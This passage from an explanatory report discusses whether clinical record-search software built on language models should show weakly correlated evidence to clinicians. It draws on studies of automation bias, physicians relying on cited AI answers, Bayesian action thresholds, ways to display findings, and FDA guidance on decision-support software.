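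The way a program presents the strength of evidence can help doctors interpret it. In *Presentation of Diagnostic Information to Doctors May Change Their Interpretation* (Ben-Shlomo, Collin and colleagues, 2015), 874 doctors, most of them in the UK, read about an invented disease with a starting probability of 50%. A positive blood test had a likelihood ratio of 6, so the correct probability was 86%. Of the doctors who read a short text that included this ratio, 11.8% got the answer right, compared with 39.9% of those given a graph that converted starting probabilities into final ones. The graph also raised the share of doctors who said they would treat the patient, from 55.7% to 65.1%, apparently because more of them understood how likely the disease was. Most doctors given the graph were still wrong, even though the calculation was easier than any that a real record would require.

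### Risk information that nobody requested

A finding can change what a clinician does without changing what they think is wrong with the patient. In *How decontextualised risk information affects clinicians' understanding of risk and uncertainty*, Burns, Shephard and colleagues (2025) interviewed nine general practitioners in Cornwall, four of them still in training. The doctors thought aloud as they worked through written cases that looked low-risk. The researchers then introduced an unrequested risk score or test result that pointed to something serious.

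In one case, a woman with heavy menstrual bleeding was anaemic, which would explain her shortness of breath. But another clinician had ordered a D-dimer test, which can suggest a clot in the lungs, and it was positive. D-dimer also rises for many other reasons, so the result is much like weakly correlated evidence.

Such information tended to dominate the consultation once the doctors had seen it. One remarked that it had not changed the likely diagnosis, but "it still changes how you feel about the consultation". Several felt they had to act on it or justify not acting to the patient, colleagues and possibly a court. They worried that a critic would point to the documented number if the patient later proved to have the serious condition. Some described ordering tests or referrals mainly to protect themselves.

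Others overrode the information. One doctor looked at the components of a sepsis score, saw that each was only slightly abnormal, and noted that the patient's blood pressure might always be low. A clinician could do the same when the model brings up a shunt, by asking what the shunt would have to do to cause low pressure and whether anything in the notes suggests that it has.

Nine interviews can't show how often doctors respond in either way, and the researchers designed the cases to create conflict. The doctors in the study also hadn't requested the information they received, whereas a clinician who asks for evidence of low pressure has. The study is more comparable to software that gives a diagnosis unprompted, or to a search that returns a finding the clinician would never have looked for.

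### Trials of model-written answers and explanations

The best recent evidence about apparent support comes from *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), a trial in which 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each question, they saw the answer from a program called CORA, with passages cited from medical guidelines and a textbook. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

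Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But physicians who thought at least one citation supported CORA's answer were more likely to follow it, whether it was right or wrong.

| Situation | No citation judged supportive | At least one judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: adopted CORA's answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |

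Chanda and colleagues argue that a cited passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing what would establish the answer. They argue that such a citation can be more dangerous than none because it makes the answer look verified. Weakly correlated evidence might have the same effect. For example, a hurried reader might take a link to a note about a shunt as confirmation of low pressure.

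The trial does not prove that the citations changed the physicians' minds. The second row of the table covers only 48 decisions. The physicians also rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so those it had already persuaded may have been more likely to see the citations as support. And the citations were general medical texts, whereas surfaced evidence comes from the patient's own notes.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) varied the format of the explanations doctors saw, but not the relevance of the evidence. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups, and each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 published cases from a short text and one or more scans. One group had no help. The other three groups saw GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis, as a list of five possible diagnoses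 with a short justification for each, or as step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

Step-by-step reasoning raised radiologists' accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no help, while the list raised it by 2.5 points, which was not statistically significant. The formats also differed in how often radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis as the model.

| Format | Same wrong diagnosis, correct explanation | Same wrong diagnosis, incorrect explanation |
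|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| List of five | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | no such cases | 30.4% |

The explanation's correctness made much less difference than its format. Spitzer and colleagues think a list narrows the range of diagnoses doctors consider, whereas written reasoning lets them see where an argument fails. If so, a clinician might more readily discount a motorcycle accident as evidence when the output states that the accident matters only if the rider hurt their head.

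These percentages are uncertain because GPT-4 was wrong in only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format. Some radiologists would have made the same mistakes without the model. When the researchers looked only at cases where whether GPT-4 was right did not depend on the format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage.

Other studies confirm that doctors often follow wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. Explanations do not reliably prevent this. *AI Consilium* cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which physicians agreed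 with diagnoses more often when a model explained them, even though the explanations contained errors. However, all of these studies involved advice that was sometimes wrong, whereas a list containing a shunt does not state that the patient has low pressure.

Loosely related history can also affect clinicians indirectly, when they mention it to the model. In *Human-AI collaboration in large language model-assisted brain MRI differential diagnosis* (Kim, Wihl and colleagues, 2025), six radiology residents worked on 40 past MRI cases, half with ordinary internet searches and half with a search tool that ran on GPT-4. They included the correct diagnosis among their three suggestions in 61.4% of cases with the tool and 46.5% without it. But the tool's results were biased when residents mentioned history that the researchers considered irrelevant, such as a kidney transplant in a patient with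 posterior reversible encephalopathy syndrome, a swelling of the brain. That example is debatable, because drugs that prevent transplant rejection can cause the syndrome. The transplant might be a useful clue in a patient who had recently started such a drug.

None of these trials varied how strongly a true finding supported a diagnosis. Chanda and colleagues propose pairing right and wrong answers with supporting evidence, evidence that only matches the topic, contradictory evidence or no evidence. A similar experiment could give radiologists the same scan and query diagnosis, include a shunt in only some of the lists of findings, and record their estimates before and after they see the list. If radiologists average the strength of the findings, the shunt should lower their estimates when it appears beside a strong finding. If they assume the shunt is the best evidence the program could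 find, it should lower their estimates when it appears alone. If they are looking for confirmation, it should raise their estimates in both cases, and by more than its likelihood ratio warrants.

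## When showing weak evidence is harmful and when it is acceptable

Nobody has run that experiment, but hospitals already use record search, so designers have to decide now whether a program should show a clinician the shunt or the motorcycle accident. The answer depends on how readers respond to weak evidence and how much a wrong decision could harm the patient.

### The argument for showing it

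The case for showing weak evidence has four premises:

- The finding is true of the patient.
- The clinician can discount it if it means little.
- Several weak findings can add up to a good reason for concern.
- Missing a dangerous diagnosis costs far more than glancing at a useless line.

The finding needs to be more than true to be worth showing, even if a citation lets the clinician confirm it in seconds. Nearly everything in a patient's record is true, including the knee operation and the flu vaccinations, and the clinician has no time to read the whole chart. A list headed "evidence for low pressure" also implies that each item supports that diagnosis, which can exaggerate an item's significance even when the item is accurate.

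The Boston radiologists did discount weak findings such as the motorcycle accident, but they specialised in brain imaging and their rating form had a grade for weak links. A clinician at work has no such form and may lack the necessary facts. To discount a shunt by the right amount, they have to know roughly how often shunts drain too much, and probably few doctors outside neurosurgery and neuroradiology do.

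Weak findings can add up. Three unrelated findings that each have a likelihood ratio of 1.5 have a combined ratio of about 3.4, and a program that dropped each one for being weak would lose that combined evidence. But findings from one patient's notes are often related. Heart operations, anticoagulants and poor heart function tend to occur in the same people, and some findings that seem separate are the same fact in different words.

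Showing a weak finding can prevent a missed diagnosis only if it changes what the clinician does next, and that change may be a lumbar puncture or a treatment that the patient didn't need. Showing the finding can therefore do much more harm than taking a few seconds of the clinician's time. This is true even in an emergency department, where the argument that a missed diagnosis is worse than those lost seconds is most persuasive because a missed haemorrhage can kill.

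### Action thresholds

An *action threshold* is the probability of disease above which a clinician should test or treat. In the simplest case there is no test, and the clinician only has to decide whether to treat. Treating a patient who has the disease brings a benefit, B, and treating one who does not brings a harm, H. If p is the probability of disease, treatment does more good than harm on average when:

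p × B > (1 − p) × H, which is the same as p > H / (B + H)

If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10%.

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) adds a diagnostic test with its own risks, and this produces two thresholds. Below the "testing" threshold, the clinician should neither test nor treat. Above the "test-treatment" threshold, they should treat without testing. Between the two, they should test and let the result decide.

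The testing threshold is the probability at which testing and doing nothing are equally good on average. At the test-treatment threshold, testing and immediate treatment are equally good:

testing threshold = (FPF × H + T) / (FPF × H + TPF × B)

test-treatment threshold = [(1 − FPF) × H − T] / [(1 − FPF) × H + (1 − TPF) × B]

T is the harm done by the test itself. TPF and FPF are the shares of patients with and without the disease, respectively, who test positive.

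Suppose that for an invented disease, B is 100, H is 50 and T is 4.5, and the test detects 90% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of patients without the disease. The testing threshold is then 9.5 / 95, or 10%, and the test-treatment threshold is 40.5 / 55, or about 74%. The table shows how a list of weak findings should affect the assessment of a patient who starts with a 4% probability of this disease.

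| Findings on the list | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4.0% | no test |
| One with a ratio of 1.5 | 1.5 | 5.9% | no test |
| Two unrelated, 1.5 each | 2.25 | 8.6% | no test |
| Three unrelated, 1.5 each | 3.38 | 12.3% | test |
| Three that partly overlap (1.5, then 1.2 and 1.2) | 2.16 | 8.3% | no test |
| Three restatements of one fact | 1.5 | 5.9% | no test |

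One weak finding, however accurate, leaves this patient well below the threshold for ordering the test, so it doesn't change the decision. Three unrelated findings justify the test. If all three restate the same finding, the test isn't justified, but a reader who counts them separately will reach an estimate of 12.3% and order it anyway.

In this example, that mistake does more harm than the correct use of three findings does good. If treating a sick patient is worth 100, testing at 12.3% has an average net benefit of 2.2, while testing at 5.9% has an average net harm of 3.9. A more serious disease or a safer test would change these figures. Still, anyone who defends a long list because weak findings add up should also want the program to remove repeated findings.

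A single finding with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 can move a patient from no testing to testing only if the patient's starting probability is between 6.9% and 10%. At 30%, the finding adds nine percentage points, but the clinician should test with or without it. Near the upper threshold, it would raise a patient's probability from 70% to 78%, changing the decision from testing to immediate treatment. This is a riskier use of weak evidence, because the clinician would skip a test that might have shown the diagnosis to be wrong.

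The threshold also depends on the action. If the test in the example were harmless, the testing threshold would fall to 5.3%, and one weak finding would be enough to justify the test. Looking something up in the record is nearly harmless and may take half a minute. A history of heart operations is therefore a good reason to check the medication list for an anticoagulant, even if it is a poor reason to do a lumbar puncture in the same patient. Weak evidence does harm when clinicians skip the quick check and take the more burdensome step, as some of the general practitioners interviewed in Cornwall said they did to protect themselves from criticism.

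### The argument for withholding it

The argument against showing weak evidence is that clinicians have little attention to spare and misjudge such evidence, and that presenting a finding as support implies more support than it gives.

In Boston, Flan-T5 returned an average of between two and three weakly correlated items per search. At 35 seconds each, checking them would take about 80 seconds, a noticeable part of a 20-minute visit. But a reader does not have to check every item, and can stop early if the strongest evidence comes first.

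Withholding weak evidence can also do harm. A clinician who gets an empty list may think the record contains nothing relevant, and with Flan-T5 they could have been wrong because of a synonym. Ahsan and colleagues found that the model missed essential evidence about the patient's radiation therapy when the query was "chemoradiation necrosis", but found it when they used the more common term "radiation necrosis". In another search, for "sinus disease", CBERT returned passages about heart rhythms with "sinus" in their names, and 90% of its evidence was useless. But a radiologist who saw those passages could at least tell what had gone wrong.

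Readers may let weak evidence dilute stronger findings, or they may treat it as confirmation. These errors push their estimates in opposite directions, and nobody has measured which is more common when clinicians search records. Hiding weak findings therefore might not make the estimates more accurate. Hospitals still show doctors positive screening results, even though doctors misjudge what those results mean.

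The objection about implied support is harder to answer. A clinician who reads "evidence for intracranial hypotension: ventriculoperitoneal shunt" could reasonably think the program had found something about this patient's pressure. The same words under the heading "surgical history" would imply almost nothing. Changing the heading would remove the exaggeration, but a neutral history doesn't answer the clinician's question. The clinician would have to work out the link between shunts and low pressure without help.

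Weak evidence is hardest to justify showing when it repeats another item or the reader already has it, because it takes time to read and can only mislead. A single finding that leads to a quick check is the easiest to justify.

### What radiologists prefer to read

The trial that AuntMinnie described shows that radiologists like fuller histories. In *Radiologically Relevant Clinical History Summarization with Large Language Models*, Serapio, Chen and colleagues (2026) used records from the University of California San Francisco from 2012 to 2024. They recruited 20 radiologists with 2 to 25 years of experience to compare four versions of the reason for a scan. The referring clinician wrote one, a radiologist prepared another, and two language models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-7B Instruct, wrote the others from the patient's notes. The analysis covered 241 scans,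 each evaluated twice.

| Model | Top score for comprehensiveness | Top score for factuality |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.1% | 68.1% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B Instruct | 28.4% | 59.8% |

Both models scored significantly higher than the referring clinicians on these two measures. The radiologists ranked Claude's version first for usefulness in interpreting the scan in 44.6% of evaluations, and first overall in 44.2%. If the four versions were equally good, each would come first about 25% of the time. Comprehensiveness was the strongest influence on the overall ranking in 65.8% of ratings.

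The result supports showing more of the record, but it doesn't establish that the extra history improves diagnosis. The study had radiologists score and rank texts and didn't measure the accuracy of their diagnoses. A program can also raise its comprehensiveness score by adding true findings of little value. If a history mentions a headache on standing and a recent change to a shunt's valve, adding two old heart operations and a motorcycle accident would make it more comprehensive and no less factual, though less concise, but wouldn't make low pressure any more likely.

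Preference and accuracy have not always matched in earlier work. In the trial by Spitzer and colleagues, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons was the most comprehensive of the three formats but did not significantly improve radiologists' accuracy.

The preference may still be sensible, because radiologists use a patient's history to choose the protocol (which scan to do and how) as well as to make a diagnosis. Claude's version came first for choosing the protocol in 40.9% of evaluations. An MRI scanner's magnet can change the setting of some shunt valves, so the team needs to know about a shunt even if it is weak evidence of low pressure. Sohn Lab's *Large Language Models Improve Clinical History Summarization for Radiology*, a summary by the group that ran the trial, concludes only that carefully validated tools "could" improve the choice of protocol and the interpretation of scans.

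To test whether showing weak evidence improves diagnosis, researchers would need cases with a known final diagnosis. They could randomly give radiologists either a short history with only the strong findings or a longer one that adds weak ones, then compare their accuracy and the further tests they order.

### The demyelination case

In the Boston search for demyelination, the most useful text came from a pathology report that pointed to glioma instead. Ahsan and colleagues note that doctors often biopsy brain tissue to tell the two apart. The radiologist preferred CBERT because it returned passages from that report.

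Meanwhile, Flan-T5's hallucinated support for demyelination included not only numbness and tingling but also axonal degeneration, a deterioration of nerve fibres that often accompanies the condition. (The evaluation set had only one patient with this query diagnosis, so the radiologist's preference and the hallucinations almost certainly concern the same person.)

A list of supporting findings could have misled the reader even without the hallucinations. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the scan leaves a 60% probability of demyelination and a 40% probability of glioma. The notes also contain three unrelated findings, each 1.5 times as common with demyelination as with glioma. A reader who sees only those findings will raise the probability of demyelination from 60% to 84%. But if the pathology findings are 20 times as common with glioma, the probability of demyelination given the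 whole record is only 20%. With any similar numbers, adding the pathology report would help much more than improving the list.

The case also weakens the argument that a clinician can always discount weak evidence. Here, the clinician would have to know that stronger evidence existed, and the two-step prompt had no step for finding it. CBERT had no such step either, so its success with this patient was partly luck. One radiologist's preference in one case can't show how often records contain such decisive evidence against the query diagnosis.

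A program could look for such evidence by running the same search for the comparison diagnosis. If the query were glioma, the pathology report would be strong support. A finding that appeared in both lists would help little in choosing between the two conditions. For example, the craniopharyngioma patient's operations and pituitary failure would also appear in a search for pituitary adenoma. The second search helps only if someone thinks of the right alternative, so the program might have to suggest one.

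### Ways to display weak evidence

A program can handle weak evidence in ways other than showing or hiding it. Researchers have partly tested some of these, but mostly on models or through clinicians' ratings.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Rank findings by strength | Weak items hide strong ones | Clinicians rated more of the top items useful (McInerney and colleagues) |
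| State the intermediate condition and check for it | Readers assume the missing link | No direct test |
| Merge repeats | Readers count one fact several times | No direct test |
| Show evidence against the diagnosis | The list is one-sided | Models became more accurate when they had to compare diagnoses (Feng and colleagues), with no trial in clinicians |
| Withhold | Weak items take time and can mislead | Confidence scores identified hallucinated evidence (Ahsan and colleagues), with no test of filtering weak evidence |

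Ranking is the best-supported approach, because McInerney and colleagues had clinicians grade the results for usefulness. But a hurried reader may assume that the top item is strong even when every finding on the list is weak. A ranked list therefore also needs to show how strong each finding is, for example by estimating how far it should move a given probability. A graph may convey this better than text, as it did in the trial by Ben-Shlomo and colleagues.

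#### Checking the missing link

For the motorcycle accident, the program could state that the accident matters only if the rider hurt their head, then search the record for a head injury. If it finds one, it can show the injury instead of the accident. If a scan has ruled one out, it can leave out the accident. If the notes don't show whether there was one, it can show the accident and say what information is missing.

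The check depends on how well the program searches the notes. In the invented example from earlier, 40% of riders had a head injury. Suppose the notes record all of these injuries and the program finds 70% of them, the share of relevant notes that Flan-T5 identified. When the program finds no head injury, the rider still has a 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.60), or about 17%, chance of having one. The probability of pneumocephalus falls from about 2% to 0.9%, while a scan that excluded a head injury would lower it to 0.1%. The program should therefore display "no head injury found in the notes" differently from "scan shows no head injury".

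Spitzer and colleagues' results for step-by-step reasoning offer some indirect but uncertain support for this remedy. A stated link can also be false, as in the Boston team's early output about a feeding tube and the brain. The program would therefore need a medical source for the link as well as a citation for the finding.

#### Merging and withholding

Merging repeats seems the safest change because it removes no facts. A line such as "shunt, mentioned in nine notes, most recently in March" takes less time to read than nine lines, and the reader can still open each note. But the program has to distinguish repeated mentions from repeated events. The patient with suspected craniopharyngioma had two resections, and a program that merged them would hide the second operation, which might suggest that a tumour had come back.

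Withholding evidence well is harder. Whether a finding matters depends on the patient's base rate, the available action and the other findings, and the clinician usually gives the program none of this information. A filter that judged each finding separately and removed those with a likelihood ratio below 2 would have removed all three unrelated findings for the patient who started at 4%, and that patient should have had the test.

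A program can put weak findings behind a link below the stronger ones instead of deleting them. The link takes almost no attention, and a clinician who is close to a decision can still open it. If the program finds nothing strong, it should report that clearly, because people who see only a weak item may wrongly assume that a thorough search has ruled out anything better. The program can delete irrelevant items, and findings whose explanation is false, without losing evidence.

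Showing evidence against the diagnosis should probably come before refinements such as ranking and merging, which can't correct a list that leaves out the pathology report. Comparing rival diagnoses helped the models in the EVD-Harness tests. A trial could show whether a two-sided list also helps clinicians, or whether they mainly read the side they expected to be right.

### US guidance on reviewing the basis of a recommendation

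The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes decision-support software from the definition of a device if it meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or certain signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support or provide recommendations to health professionals. It must also let those professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

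The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these criteria. The FDA issued this version on January 29, 2026, to replace one from earlier that month. The guidance is not binding, and developers may use another approach if clinicians can still review the basis of a recommendation. Software that fails a criterion is not illegal, but it generally falls under the rules for devices. To meet the criterion on independent review, the FDA recommends that developers provide:

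- the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
- the medical information it needs, with instructions for obtaining it and requirements for its quality
- a plain-language account of how the software works, the data behind it and the results of studies that tested it
- relevant information about the individual patient, including what is missing or unexpected in the data

A citation to the note about a shunt helps with the last item, but it covers only what the record contains. The FDA also wants clinicians to see a recommendation in the context of what is known and unknown about the patient. After a motorcycle accident, an obvious unknown is whether the rider has a head injury, so a program that reports the result of a check for one would fit the guidance well. The FDA adds that the inputs to a recommendation should not omit material information. A list of evidence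 for demyelination that left out the pathology report would be hard to reconcile with that advice.

The agency also warns against information overload. It recommends putting the information most relevant to the decision first and making further detail available as appropriate, which is close to ranking findings and placing the weak ones behind a link. But it does not ask developers to grade how strongly each of a patient's findings supports a diagnosis. It comes closest in an example about software that lists cancer drugs, where the developer briefly summarizes the strength of each clinical study, including details such as the number of patients and whether there was a comparison group. A record-search program could give similar details for the association between a shunt and low pressure.

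#### Urgent decisions and scans

The FDA believes that software for urgent decisions can't meet the criterion on independent review, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to examine the basis for the software's recommendation. The agency is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, which can lead people to follow wrong advice or to miss something because the software did not prompt them. The FDA claims that urgency makes this bias worse, but the only source its guidance cites for the claim is a 2004 conference paper on time-critical decision support. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA has not settled when a decision counts as time-critical.

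This matters for the search Ahsan and colleagues had in mind, which takes place in an emergency department. At a March town hall, transcribed in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the agency's Aneesh Deoras explained that an acute-care setting does not by itself make software a device. Software that uses a large language model can also qualify for the exclusion if it lets clinicians review the basis of its recommendations. A search for the cause of a long-standing headache therefore seems more likely to qualify than a search for a suspected haemorrhage in a patient who may need surgery within the hour, even if both use the same program and produce the same kind of list.

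One possible remedy is for the program to leave out a shunt that the radiologist has already seen, but it would first have to determine whether the shunt was visible on the scan. If it did this by analysing the image, the FDA would treat that function as a device. Using the radiologist's written report would not raise the same problem. At the town hall, Deoras described software that summarises a radiologist's written findings and recommends a diagnosis. He said that the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for such software if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

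The FDA notes that some developers may need usability tests to check whether clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation. Deoras said the agency has no specific recommendations for the content of these tests. A developer could use them to see whether clinicians change their estimates by a sensible amount after reading a weak finding. Testing only whether clinicians can open the source note would not show this.

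In August 2026, the FDA (2026) also published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on how to assess their risks and monitor them after release. Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the discussion paper contains 26 questions and is neither draft nor final guidance.
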